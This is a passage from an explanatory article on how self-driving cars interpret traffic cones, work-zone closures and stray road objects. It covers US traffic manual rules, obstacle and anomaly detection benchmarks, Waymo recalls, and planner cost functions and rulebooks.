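# Self-driving cars and unusual road objects: how rules for cones and closures are made, changed across a fleet and tested

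## What cones, closures and stray objects ask of a self-driving car

In a self-driving car, an automated driving system (ADS) made up of hardware and software drives instead of a human. The software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to choose the car's path and speed. Most roads are regular enough for this on most days, because the lanes match the map and the signals work. Temporary traffic control disrupts that regularity by using cones, signs, barriers, vehicles and people to change a road's rules for a limited time. Roads can also contain things that aren't meant to direct traffic, such as floodwater and fallen boxes.

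A self-driving car should respond to an orange cone according to where the cone is and how it is placed. A slanting row of about a dozen cones closes a lane, and a car in that lane should merge out before the row cuts it off. A cone lying on its side in an open lane is more like litter, so the car should slow, steer round it if there is room, and carry on. A cone on the pavement (the sidewalk, in American usage) usually has no bearing on the road, and the car should keep to the centre of its lane. Protesters have also put cones on the bonnets of robotaxis to immobilise them. A cone there doesn't mark a closure, but the car still shouldn't drive off, because the cone may cover a sensor and the person who put it there may be standing in front of the bumper.

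Identifying a cone, even with perfect accuracy, therefore does little to determine how the car should drive. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) compares reference paths with those from Qwen2.5, a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. The recurring failures it lists include overreaction to signs and errors when dense drums or cones stand on a sidewalk, where the car should simply follow the lane centre.

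### Physical meaning and instruction

An object on the road has a physical meaning, which is what happens if the car hits it, and a meaning as an instruction, which is where the car may go because the object is there. A human driver takes in both at once, but it helps to separate them.

A cone is useful only as an instruction to drivers, since it is barely a physical obstacle. In *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) requires cones to be made of a material that a vehicle can strike without being damaged. Drums, the larger striped barrels, must be lightweight and deformable and cannot be metal, but FHWA notes that they "give the appearance of being formidable obstacles" and so command respect. A temporary traffic barrier, by contrast, is there to protect the work space. FHWA counts it as a traffic control device only when it takes the place of a line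 of cones and carries markings that guide traffic.

Stray objects carry no instruction, and the danger they pose is often hard to judge. A cardboard box in the lane may be empty or full of tools. A flooded stretch of road is a hazard even if nobody has put up a sign yet. A shut gate is both an obstacle and an instruction, while a closure sign next to a gap wide enough for a car is only an instruction. Software has to consider both collision damage and instructions, because it would drive through a row of cones if it considered only damage and into the box if it considered only instructions.

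### What the US manual prescribes

The FHWA text is Part 6 of the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the national standard for traffic control devices on all public roads. The current edition took effect on 18 January 2024 (Federal Register, 2023). In the manual, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. WisDOT, Wisconsin's transport department, explains that an "Option" is a permitted practice and that "Support" text carries no mandate. The manual is written for the agencies and contractors who place the devices. It describes what drivers are supposed to understand from the devices and advises having statutes to enforce that meaning.

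FHWA defines a traffic control device as one whose primary purpose is to communicate a regulatory, warning or guidance message to road users. The public body or road owner with jurisdiction is responsible for temporary devices. A cone on a car's bonnet fits neither description, which is a better reason than its shape for not letting it determine the car's route.

A typical work zone has four areas. Signs in the advance warning area alert drivers to the work zone ahead, and devices in the transition area move traffic out of its normal path. The activity area contains the work space, which is closed to road users, and often an empty buffer beside or in front of it. Traffic returns to its normal path in the termination area.

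The slanting row of cones in the transition area is a taper, and its length follows from a formula. With *W* the sideways shift in feet and *S* the speed in miles per hour, the basic length *L* in feet is:

- *L* = *WS*²/60, at 40 mph or less
- *L* = *WS*, at 45 mph or more

A taper that forces drivers to merge should be at least *L* long. For a 12-foot lane, that is 180 feet at 30 mph and 780 feet at 65 mph. The gap in feet between cones in the taper should be no more than the speed limit in miles per hour, so the 65 mph taper needs about thirteen cones. On the straight stretch that follows, the cones can be twice as far apart, up to 130 feet.

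At a spacing of 130 feet, half a dozen cars would fit end to end between two neighbouring cones, with no barrier in the way, and a car at 65 mph covers the gap in about 1.4 seconds. The software has to infer the closed edge of the lane from these small, widely separated objects. If the wind blows one cone away, the gap grows to 260 feet, but the lane is still closed. FHWA asks crews to guard against wind and passing traffic displacing cones, so the toppled cone in the four-cone example may be litter or may belong to a closure, and the software can only tell which from the surroundings. Crews must also remove devices as soon as practical once they are no longer needed, but a lone upright cone at the kerb may be one that somebody forgot.

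Cones also take priority over painted lane markings. On shorter jobs the permanent markings often stay visible, and FHWA then recommends devices that emphasise the path drivers should take instead. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for driving models in several countries, includes a British work zone where cones shift the lane to the left. The expected action is to follow the cones or arrows and reduce speed, because "temporary rules override default markings". Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), the California transport department's adopted version of the manual's chapter on accommodating automated vehicles, warns that driving systems can misread half-erased lines and put the vehicle in the wrong position. It suggests, but does not require, that agencies consider spacing cones closer together or using wider reflective material on them.

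Closure signs are stricter than cones but also more conditional. ROAD CLOSED is a regulatory sign, like a stop sign, and applies to everyone except contractors' equipment and officially authorised vehicles. Agencies must not use it where traffic can still get through on fewer lanes or where the closure is further on. If the closure is further on, a different sign admits local traffic up to that point, and crews usually leave part of the road's width unblocked by the barricade so that residents can pass. A self-driving car therefore can't tell from a camera image of the barricade alone whether it may enter, because that depends on whether its destination is before the closure.

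### Two errors

A self-driving car can make two kinds of mistake with these objects. It can obey one that means nothing, stopping for a cone that closes nothing or avoiding a lane because of equipment on the pavement. The car then usually ends up stopped in a live road with traffic, perhaps including an ambulance, behind it. It can also ignore an object that matters and drive through a taper into a space that people believe is free of cars.

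Driving into a closed lane is usually more dangerous than blocking a road. Where crews leave a buffer ahead of the work space, the manual's suggested length at 65 mph is 645 feet, the same as its stopping distance for that speed. A car that enters the closed lane at 65 mph and does not slow down crosses the buffer in under seven seconds. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled 3,871 driving systems in June 2026 because the software might drive into closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). Stopping is not a safe default either, because a car stopped in a fast lane is an obstacle, and one stopped at the entrance to a work zone may be in the crew's way.

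Reducing unnecessary stops for stray cones tends to make a self-driving car miss more real closures, and vice versa. If engineers require three cones in a line before the software treats a lane as closed, the car will stop less often for strays, but it will also miss a closure where the wind has blown away all but two cones. Better perception reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it, because some cones are ambiguous even to a person standing next to them.

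### The parts of the driving system

Caltrans' *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2026) gives the commonly used definitions, which come largely from the engineering standard SAE J3016. An automated driving system (ADS) can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, though possibly only under certain conditions. Driver assistance does not qualify as an ADS, because a person must keep watching the road while the car steers and brakes.

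Engineers have traditionally divided the software into stages. Perception turns sensor data into objects, lanes and signals. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next. The planner chooses the car's path and speed. Any of these stages can mishandle cones. Perception may miss a cone at night, or detect thirteen cones but fail to recognize that they form a line. The cones themselves stay still, but prediction must account for a worker behind them who may step out and a driver alongside who is about to merge. Even with accurate information, the planner may set too small a penalty for crossing the line of cones.

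An end-to-end system merges the stages into one learned model that turns sensor data into a path. Its developers train it on examples of driving and need not write a separate rule for cones. Such a model might learn the whole pattern of a closure, but if it gets cones wrong, there may be no line of code to correct. *WZPlanner* (2026) applies the approach to work zones, with synthetic scenes in which curves mark the driving path, the lane boundaries and the edge of the work zone.

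Neither design has solved the problem. *WZPlanner* calls safe navigation in work zones an open problem, because lanes shift, shoulders become travel lanes and unmapped detours appear. According to *WorkDrive* (2026), cones, barrels and arrow boards reshape the drivable space, so learned assumptions that work in routine driving fail. Caltrans lists temporary devices and flaggers (workers who direct traffic by hand) among the things that driving systems have trouble interpreting. These are general judgements about the technology, not measurements of how often any particular company's cars fail.

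The first of two arrangements that limit the damage is the operating scope, which standards call the operational design domain. It covers the roads, weather and times in which the system is approved to drive. A company can exclude freeways or heavy rain, but it can hardly exclude cones, because a crew may dig a trench in an approved street within an hour.

The other is remote assistance, in which people respond to a car's requests for help or suggest a path from a distance. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, describes it as guidance, without direct control of the vehicle, that a car can request when it meets conditions beyond its design. BSI (2023), the British standards body, likewise excludes the driving task and any immediate safety-critical intervention from its definition. An assistant can look through the cameras and confirm that a cone does not mark a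 closure, and the car then drives itself past. This suits a car that has stopped for a meaningless object, since it has time to wait for an answer. It helps far less when a car ignores a meaningful object, because software that gives the cones no weight has nothing to trigger a request, and seven seconds is short notice for a person who is not driving.

### Updates and recalls

When engineers change how the software treats cones, they build a new release, a version of the driving software to install on many cars. An over-the-air update sends the release, or sometimes only a changed setting, to the cars wirelessly. The new release may fix a fault, but it may also introduce a regression, a fault in something the previous release did correctly.

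In the United States, such a correction can be a recall even though no car goes back to a garage, because the legal test is whether there is a safety defect, however it is repaired. *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*, a booklet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a safety defect as a problem that makes the vehicle unreasonably dangerous and that other vehicles of the same design may share. A bad rule for cones, copied across a fleet, can meet both conditions. The manufacturer must then notify the agency and the owners and provide a free remedy. Bloomberg Law's *Over the Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers* notes that owners get a letter by first-class mail even if their cars have already received the fix wirelessly.

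Carmakers have not always accepted that an over-the-air fix for a safety defect is a recall. Morris (2021) reports that Tesla did not file a recall when it updated its Autopilot driver-assistance software to better identify parked emergency vehicles, and that NHTSA insisted in writing that such a fix needs an accompanying filing. Smith (2024), in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, agrees with the agency that these fixes should be called recalls and argues that an easy fix does not make the original danger any less serious. He proposes the term "virtual recall" for those done wirelessly, which hardly inconvenience owners and can reach nearly every affected car.

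Smith also stresses that many over-the-air updates are not recalls. A manufacturer doesn't have to file a recall to make a reasonably safe system safer, or to change something unrelated to safety, though people often disagree about which updates require one. A company could therefore send its whole fleet an update meant to make cars hesitate less at stray cones without a recall notice, if it judged the hesitation a nuisance rather than a safety defect.

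## How the car detects an object it has seldom seen

Many times a second, the perception software turns raw sensor readings into a list of the objects around the car. Each entry has a class, a position and a confidence, for example "cone, 40 metres ahead, half a metre left of the lane centre, 93%". This works well for cars, pedestrians and other objects that are common in the training data, but less well for rare ones such as a mattress, a chain across a driveway or an unusual row of cones.

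### From sensor data to a labelled object

A camera supplies a grid of pixels, and a neural network that has learned from hand-labelled images works out what they show. Some networks draw a box around each object. Others perform segmentation, which means giving every pixel a class such as road, car or person. Either way, the network computes a raw score *z*ₖ for each class *k* that it knows, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

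*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The class with the highest probability becomes the label, and the software usually uses that probability as the label's confidence score. The image shows the object's direction accurately but its distance only roughly. Lidar supplies the distance, and radar adds speed. The software combines these measurements to place the object on the road, then matches it with the objects from the previous moment, so that a cone in twenty successive images counts as one cone.

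The weakness comes from the softmax formula, which makes the probabilities of the known classes add up to 100% and leaves no share for "none of these". Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street images, has 19 classes, none of them for cones or mattresses. A network trained on it might rate a mattress as 45% wall and 30% car, and so label it a wall. It might also rate the mattress's grey fabric as 95% road and miss the object. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) reports that networks with fixed classes often mislabel unknown objects or overlook them entirely. Overlooking an object is worse, because a planner that receives the label "wall" will still avoid the spot.

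### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

Engineers can avoid the need to identify an object by having the car look for anything solid on the road. A common tool is the occupancy grid, which divides the ground around the car into small cells, stores the probability that each one is occupied, and updates those probabilities with every laser pulse. Suppose a cell starts at even odds, and each pulse that bounces back from it multiplies the odds by 7/3. Three such returns bring the odds to 12.7 to 1, or 93%, and the planner treats the cell as blocked, whatever the object is.

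A pulse that crosses the cell and hits nothing lowers the odds that the cell is occupied, for example to 2/3 of their previous value. This makes thin objects hard to detect, since most pulses pass above or below something like a chain strung across a driveway. One return and three misses leave the odds at 0.69 to 1, or 41%, so the cell looks more likely empty than occupied. Real systems use finer models, but they still need a rule for how much a few weak returns should count.

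Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo submitted that May. NHTSA had asked about seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later told it of nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. Nobody was injured. Waymo installed the corrected release across the fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024, so the last collision happened during the rollout. Its safety board decided on the recall four months after the rollout ended.

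Waymo attributed the collisions to how the software detected the objects or to how it responded after detecting them, and it entered "not reported" in the field for the cause. The chain arithmetic above therefore describes only one possible mechanism. Thinness can't explain every collision, because some of the objects were gates, which are large. According to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*, the agency said that several incidents in its wider investigation involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". The filing gives no mileage, so a collision rate can't be calculated from the sixteen collisions.

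Solid-object detection may also miss floodwater, because it looks for things that stick up from the road and floodwater lies flat. Marking a cell as occupied doesn't show whether a box is empty or full, or whether a cone is closing a lane or fell off a truck.

### Anomaly scores and their measures

A different approach keeps the classifier and measures how badly its classes fit. The simplest anomaly score is one minus the highest class probability:

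*S* = 1 − maxₖ *p*ₖ

Each pixel's score is 1 minus the probability the network gives to its most likely class. A tarmac pixel rated 97% likely to be road scores 0.03, and a mattress pixel rated 45% likely to be wall scores 0.55. The software flags every pixel that scores above a chosen threshold. The score fails when the network is confidently wrong. If it rated the mattress pixel 95% likely to be road, the pixel would score only 0.05.

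To compare scores, researchers rank pixels from most to least anomalous and check the ranking against human labels. Suppose a method ranks ten pixels, four on a fallen box and six on the road, in this order: box, box, road, box, road, road, box, road, road, road. Recall is the share of box pixels that the method has flagged by a given point in the ranking. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to the box.

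- **Average precision (AP)** is the mean of the precision at each box pixel. Here it is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/7) / 4, or about 83%.
- **The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95)** is the share of road pixels that the method flags wrongly when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the box. With four box pixels, that means catching all four, so the threshold must drop to seventh place. Three of the six road pixels are above it, and the rate is 50%.

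Higher AP and lower FPR95 are better. A method that ranked pixels at random would have an AP close to the obstacles' share of the image, which is often well below 1%.

Both measures count pixels, not objects, so two methods with the same score can affect driving differently. A method can reach 95% recall while missing only the edges of every obstacle, which is harmless, or while missing a few small obstacles completely. Likewise, an FPR95 of 0.07% on a 1,920 by 1,080 image allows up to about 1,450 wrongly flagged pixels. These would hardly matter if they were scattered along the kerb, but they could make the car brake unnecessarily if they formed one 38-by-38 patch in the middle of the lane.

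### Road-anomaly benchmarks

*Segment Me If You Can* is a benchmark of real photographs, created in response to the complaint that earlier test sets were synthetic or inconsistently labelled. Its paper, *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, describes networks with fixed classes as ill-equipped for unseen objects. The benchmark's page describes two tracks. In the anomaly track, methods must find objects outside the 19 Cityscapes classes, such as a horse-drawn carriage, anywhere in the image. In the obstacle track, they must find anything on the road that isn't drivable surface. Yan and Elger count 100 test images in the anomaly track and 327 in the obstacle track, which concentrates on small hazards, some at night or in bad weather.

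Fishyscapes has two parts. Lost & Found consists of real images with small objects on the road, and Static consists of Cityscapes scenes with foreign objects pasted in. A smaller dataset, RoadAnomaly, has 60 images of animals, rocks and debris.

Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, compare their own method with about a dozen others. The best figures in their comparison, in per cent, are:

| Benchmark | Highest AP | Lowest FPR95 |
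|---|---|---|
| Segment Me If You Can, anomaly track | 96.59 (LARAD) | 1.98 (UNO) |
| Segment Me If You Can, obstacle track | 95.29 (MultiShiftSeg) | 0.05 (OoDDINO) |
| RoadAnomaly | 96.39 (PixOOD) | 3.96 (LARAD) |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 93.55 (PixOOD) | 0.54 (PixOOD) |
| Fishyscapes Static | 97.97 (LARAD) | 0.04 (LARAD) |

Detection methods have improved quickly. In the same comparison, a leading method from 2022 had an AP of 49.10 on the anomaly track and 5.00 on the obstacle track, and by 2023 another had scored above 90 on both. The plain softmax score does far worse on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) lists it with an AP of 1.3 and an FPR95 of 44.8.

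Much of the gain came from networks that propose whole regions and classify each region instead of each pixel. The probabilities these networks give for a pixel needn't add up to 100%, so a pixel gets a high anomaly score when the network can't confidently assign it to any region.

No method is best on every benchmark, though. PixOOD has the best results on Lost & Found, but its FPR95 on the anomaly track is 54.33, which means it flags more than half of the normal pixels. A company that chooses a detector from one column of the table could get one that does poorly on the others.

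Mu and colleagues argue that most methods learn to detect unfamiliar textures and therefore miss a familiar object in the wrong place, such as a cone that is harmless at the roadside but dangerous in the lane. To train LARAD for this problem, they cut ordinary background objects out of Cityscapes images, placed them on the road, and removed implausible results by hand. Adding more than 6,000 of these images to the training data raised LARAD's AP on RoadAnomaly from 92.08 to 94.13.

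LARAD's emphasis on layout hurt its performance on Lost & Found, where the objects are small and isolated and its AP is 77.81. It also flagged a carriage and some distant mountains as road anomalies. LARAD takes 0.073 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 7 feet. Mu and colleagues leave real-time use on in-car hardware to future work.

Other methods from 2026 avoid special training by building on large pretrained models. Yan and Elger take the area that a segmentation network labels as road, fill in its outline and treat the holes as possible obstacles. They crop each hole and pass it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, along with descriptions of the 19 known classes. The method treats the object as known if the best match is above 80%, and as an anomaly otherwise. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for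 Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) takes the places where a general segmentation model has low confidence and checks them against estimated depth. This check keeps obstacles that rise above the road plane and rejects false alarms such as stains and shadows, which lie flat in it. It would presumably reject a flooded lane for the same reason.

These tests all use images, mostly with a few hundred examples or fewer. CODA, which *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* describes as a dataset for rare cases at the level of whole objects, includes unusual construction equipment. For three-dimensional data, the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists the dataset *Spotting the Unexpected*. A high score on any of them shows that a method can find an odd object. A method that flags cones in the lane will also flag each of the thirteen cones in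 a correctly placed taper, and the flags alone don't indicate to the planner that the lane is closed.

### Work-zone datasets

Work zones were scarce in the datasets that researchers normally use, so they need their own data. Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024), in *ROADWork Dataset*, gathered 7,416 images from 18 US cities and labelled 15 types of object, from cones and drums to arrow boards and police officers. They also transcribed signs, described each scene in writing and reconstructed paths that vehicles had driven through the zones. Nearly all of the images show daytime and good weather, so the dataset provides little information about work at night.

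Their first test was of open-vocabulary detectors, which search for any object a user names and so, in principle, aren't limited to a fixed set of classes. On ROADWork, however, two of these models had APs of 2.9 and 4.2, compared with about 30 for a conventional detector that Ghosh and colleagues trained on the dataset. (AP here measures how well a detector finds whole objects and matches their outlines, so the figures aren't comparable with the pixel scores above.) The result shows that a model can accept the word "drum" without having learned what a traffic drum looks like, though both models date from before 2024 and newer ones may do better.

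Location also affects detection, because barriers and panels vary from city to city even within the United States. A detector trained in one city and then adapted to the others without new labels did 13.8 points worse on barricades and 20.7 points worse on vertical panels than one trained on labelled images from every city.

Ghosh and colleagues also needed a rule for finding work zones in other image collections, since a cone in a car park doesn't make a work zone. They counted an image as a work zone if it contained at least three work-zone objects, from at least two categories, covering at least 10% of the picture. With this rule, their trained detector found 411 images in a large driving dataset, 84.9% of which actually showed work zones. The rule is good for searching archives but would be poor for driving, because a taper made only of cones has one category of object and, from a distance,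 covers far less than a tenth of the view.

### From single cones to a closed lane

The software has to combine many detections to infer a closure. It can estimate where each cone stands, link cones that are close enough to belong together, fit a line through them and compare that line with the lanes. If the line slants across a lane and then runs parallel to it, the lane is probably closed.

In the 65 mph taper described earlier, the line of cones moves 12 feet sideways over 780 feet, with a cone every 65 feet. Each cone stands only one foot further into the lane than the one before, so a one-foot error in locating a cone can make the line between two neighbours look parallel to the lane. Over six cones the shift is five feet, which is much harder to misread, but the sixth cone stands 325 feet beyond the first. To recognise the taper from 645 feet away, the manual's stopping distance for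 that speed, the software would have to locate the sixth cone accurately from 970 feet.

The linking distance is another compromise. If the software links only cones up to 130 feet apart, the spacing allowed on the straight stretch, one missing cone splits the boundary. Doubling the distance closes that gap, but the software may then also join a stray cone to an unrelated closure down the road.

Signs can warn the car before the cones come into range, if it can read them. ROADWork contains 360 different sign texts. An off-the-shelf text reader got 56.0% of the words right overall but only 13.2% on small signs, those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels. When Ghosh and colleagues first located each sign with their own detector and enlarged the crop, accuracy on small signs rose to 34.5%. Distant signs would give the car the most time, but they remain the hardest to read.

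The software combines the expectation from its stored map with sensor evidence that may contradict it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one lane in a thousand is closed at any moment, and that a single cone is 50 times as likely to appear in a closed lane as in an open one. After detecting one cone, the software should put the chance of a closure at about 5%. If it detects five cones in a slanting line, and that pattern is 5,000 times as likely in a closed lane, the chance rises to 83%. If the city has published a notice of roadworks on that street, and this raises the starting chance to one in two, a single cone is enough to raise the estimate to 98%.

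The map can also be out of date. A closure in yesterday's map may have ended overnight, and a crew may have started work an hour ago without publishing anything. The car should therefore give more weight to clear sensor readings than to an old map entry. However, detecting no cones in a blurred or partly blocked view is weak evidence that a lane has reopened.

Vision-language models could in principle judge cones, signs and layout together. *WorkDrive* finds that these models detect cones and barriers but still reason from the lane markings and permanent signs familiar from their training, and so fail to connect the cones with the right plan. It therefore uses separate perception tools to extract facts about the scene, and trains the model on explanations built from those facts. The gains on ROADWork were modest. The average distance between predicted and reference paths fell by 9.0%, and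 by another 3.0% after a further training stage that rewards consistency. *SAGE* (2026) also pairs a vision-language model with geometry to predict the path through a work zone.

Failure to infer a closure has already contributed to a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two explanations for why Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones, one of which is that the cars failed to recognise the zones.

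### Remembering an instruction

The car can use a correct reading of the scene only while its software retains it. One ROADWork sequence shows a worker holding a STOP sign and later turning it to SLOW as a truck passes. If the truck hides the worker for a few seconds, the last instruction the car detected still applies.

Waymo's recall 26E087 concerns this kind of situation. The company filed it in November 2026, on the same day as recall 26E086 over closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, there was a collision after a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer.

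AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less authoritative source that relays the filing, describes a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing vehicles then briefly hid the officer. When the intersection appeared empty, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

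Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a Waymo crash report that probably describes the same event. The month and manoeuvre match, though the public copy omits the exact day. According to the report, the crash happened in Austin at 8 mph and damaged both vehicles, with no reported injuries. An officer had directed the other driver into the intersection. The report mentions that cross traffic had cleared before the Waymo car moved, but not that the car had lost sight of an officer.

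The software should store the officer's order to stop separately from the officer's position, and keep it until something cancels it, such as the officer waving the car on. Tracking software commonly keeps a hidden object on its list for a short time and then drops it. That makes sense for a position, since a person out of sight may have walked away, but the order still applies. Likewise, the software should keep treating a lane as closed when a lorry hides the cones. Yet *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) finds that most work-zone systems process one image at a time and don't track whether the car is approaching, entering, passing through or leaving the zone.

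A stored order can also remain in memory after it no longer applies. If an officer stops the car and then drives away while a bus blocks its view, a car that waits for the officer to wave it on will wait indefinitely. Because the car is stopped, it has time to ask a remote assistant whether anyone is still directing traffic.

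## How written rules and costs decide what the car does

Once the software classifies a lane as closed or a box ahead as solid, the planner must choose among actions that all have drawbacks. A common design generates many candidate paths, discards the unacceptable ones and ranks the rest by cost. Engineers write the criteria for both discarding and ranking, so they can add a rule about cones to either.

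### From many paths to one

A candidate path specifies where the car goes over the next several seconds and how fast. A simple planner might combine five sideways positions with ten speed profiles, from braking hard to holding speed, to get fifty candidates. The planner repeats the process several times a second because the debris gets closer and the driver alongside may speed up.

Hard constraints remove candidate paths outright, such as a path that needs a tighter turn than the steering allows or one that runs through a wall. A path that clips the wall by an inch fails just like one that hits it head-on. If engineers write "never cross a line of cones" as a hard constraint, the planner removes every path between the cones before it compares how dangerous any of the paths are. If no path is left, the car needs a fallback, usually stopping.

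The planner ranks the surviving paths with a cost function, most simply a weighted sum:

*J*(*x*) = *w*₁*c*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*c*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ(*x*)

Each *c*(*x*) measures something undesirable about path *x*, such as seconds of delay or harsh braking, and each *w* is the weight that engineers give it. The planner chooses the path with the lowest total *J*. For an uncertain event, it can multiply the event's cost by its probability, so a 1% chance of a crash with a cost of 3,000 adds 30. The units are arbitrary, and only the ratios between costs affect the choice.

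How engineers measure a violation matters as much as the weight they give it. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) draw on their work at the self-driving car developer nuTonomy to discuss a speed limit of 45 km/h. If the penalty is 1 for ever exceeding the limit, a car that has already exceeded it has no reason to slow down, whereas a penalty for each second above the limit gives it one. Likewise, a single penalty for crossing a cone line doesn't grow as the car drives further along the closed lane, but a penalty for each metre would give the car a reason to leave.

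### The cones and the debris

The numbers in this example are invented. Debris lies in the car's lane, and a line of cones separates that lane from an empty, closed one. The car can brake and stay in its lane behind the debris, with a 2% chance that the vehicle behind crashes into it. A crash costs 3,000, so staying costs 0.02 × 3,000 = 60. Crossing the cone line costs 40 and carries no risk, so the car drives between the cones. If engineers raise the cost of crossing to 80, the car stays in its lane.

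At a cone cost of 40, the car enters the closed lane whenever the crash risk of staying is above 1.3%. At 80, the threshold is 2.7%. The cone cost therefore sets how much danger justifies crossing the cones, which an engineer who sees only "40" in a settings file could easily miss. Small errors in the risk estimate also matter. If the true risk were 3%, staying would cost 90, so a car with a cone cost of 80 that stayed in its lane should have crossed.

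Suppose the "line" is one displaced cone blocking the only lane. Waiting endangers nobody, but the planner assigns it a cost of 5 per second and looks ten seconds ahead, for a total of 50. The table compares this case with the debris, at the original crash risk and at a much higher one.

| Situation | Cost of staying or waiting | Cone cost 40 | Cone cost 80 | Cones above every other rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
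| Debris, 2% crash risk | 60 | Crosses | Stays | Stays |
| Displaced cone in the only lane | 50 | Passes | Waits | Waits |
| Debris, 50% crash risk | 1,500 | Crosses | Crosses | Stays |

With the higher cone cost, the car waits behind a cone that it could safely pass, probably for much longer than ten seconds. Each time the planner repeats the comparison, it looks only ten seconds ahead and gets the same costs, 50 for waiting and 80 for passing, so the car keeps waiting. It stays there until somebody moves the cone, unless the cost of delay grows with the time already spent standing still or a remote assistant intervenes.

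Engineers could instead multiply the cone cost by the probability that the cones mark a closure. In the earlier example, that probability was 5% for a single cone and 83% for five in a slanting line, so a cone cost of 80 becomes 4 and 66. The car then passes the stray cone, because 4 is less than 50, and does not cross the line in the 2% debris case, because 66 is more than 60. However, the car depends on that probability being right. If the wind has removed all but one cone from a real closure, the cost of entering it is also only 4.

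Setting the cone cost to zero would amount to a written rule to ignore cones. No company is known to have done this. The car would stop waiting at stray cones, but it would also drive through a taper unless another rule kept it out, because merging would delay it and hitting a cone does little damage.

### Strict priority and rulebooks

In a weighted sum, a large amount of something minor can outweigh something serious. At 5 per second, ten minutes of delay add as much to the sum as a crash. A strict priority order prevents this by comparing paths on the most important rule and using the next rule only to break ties. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter.

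Censi and colleagues propose a more general structure, the rulebook. Each rule scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. An outcome includes the car's path and the movements of everyone else in the scene. Engineers can rank one rule above another, give two rules equal rank or leave them unranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* violates less.

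A strict order is the special case of a rulebook in which every rule has its own rank, and a weighted sum is one way to merge rules of equal rank. Rulebooks have no hard constraints. Censi and colleagues argue that sometimes every available outcome is terrible and the car must still choose the least bad one.

In one rulebook example, a car has four options at an obstacle. It can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, swing out over the lane boundary, or swing out further on a longer path. The rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest and a short path lowest. In between are keeping clear of the obstacle and staying in the lane, which aren't ranked against each other. Stopping is therefore the worst option, and the shorter swing beats the longer one, but the rulebook doesn't decide between squeezing past and swinging out. The car squeezes past if lane keeping ranks above clearance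 and swings out if the order is reversed. Plans computed for nuTonomy's research car changed in the same way when the team reversed the two rules. If a cone line replaced the lane boundary, the same ranking would decide whether the car passes close to debris or enters the closed lane.

Another of their experiments shows that a strict ranking can lead to a more severe crash. The team fed the planner data indicating that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards the car, which was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed almost 13 metres to stop, so it couldn't avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake, and hit the vehicle there. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, the ranking ruled out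 swerving, so the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher expected speed.

The bottom row of the table has the same problem. If the cone rule ranks above every other rule, the car stays even when staying carries a 50% risk of a crash, because leaving would mean crossing the cone line. The weighted sum is 80 for crossing and 1,500 for staying, so under that method the car would cross. Reversing the order isn't much better, because the car would then cross the cones to avoid a 0.01% risk of a crash. Strict priority makes more sense for harm to people, including any workers behind the cones. The cone rule can rank lower, since much of the cones' purpose is to prevent that harm.

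Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, offers a way to keep a priority order without these extremes. The original rulebooks judge an outcome after it has happened, but a planner has to choose before it knows what other drivers will do. Wongpiromsarn, a co-author of the 2019 paper, therefore scores each path by its risk of breaking a rule and subtracts a tolerated amount:

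*r*(*x*) = max(*ρ*(*x*) − *γ*, 0)

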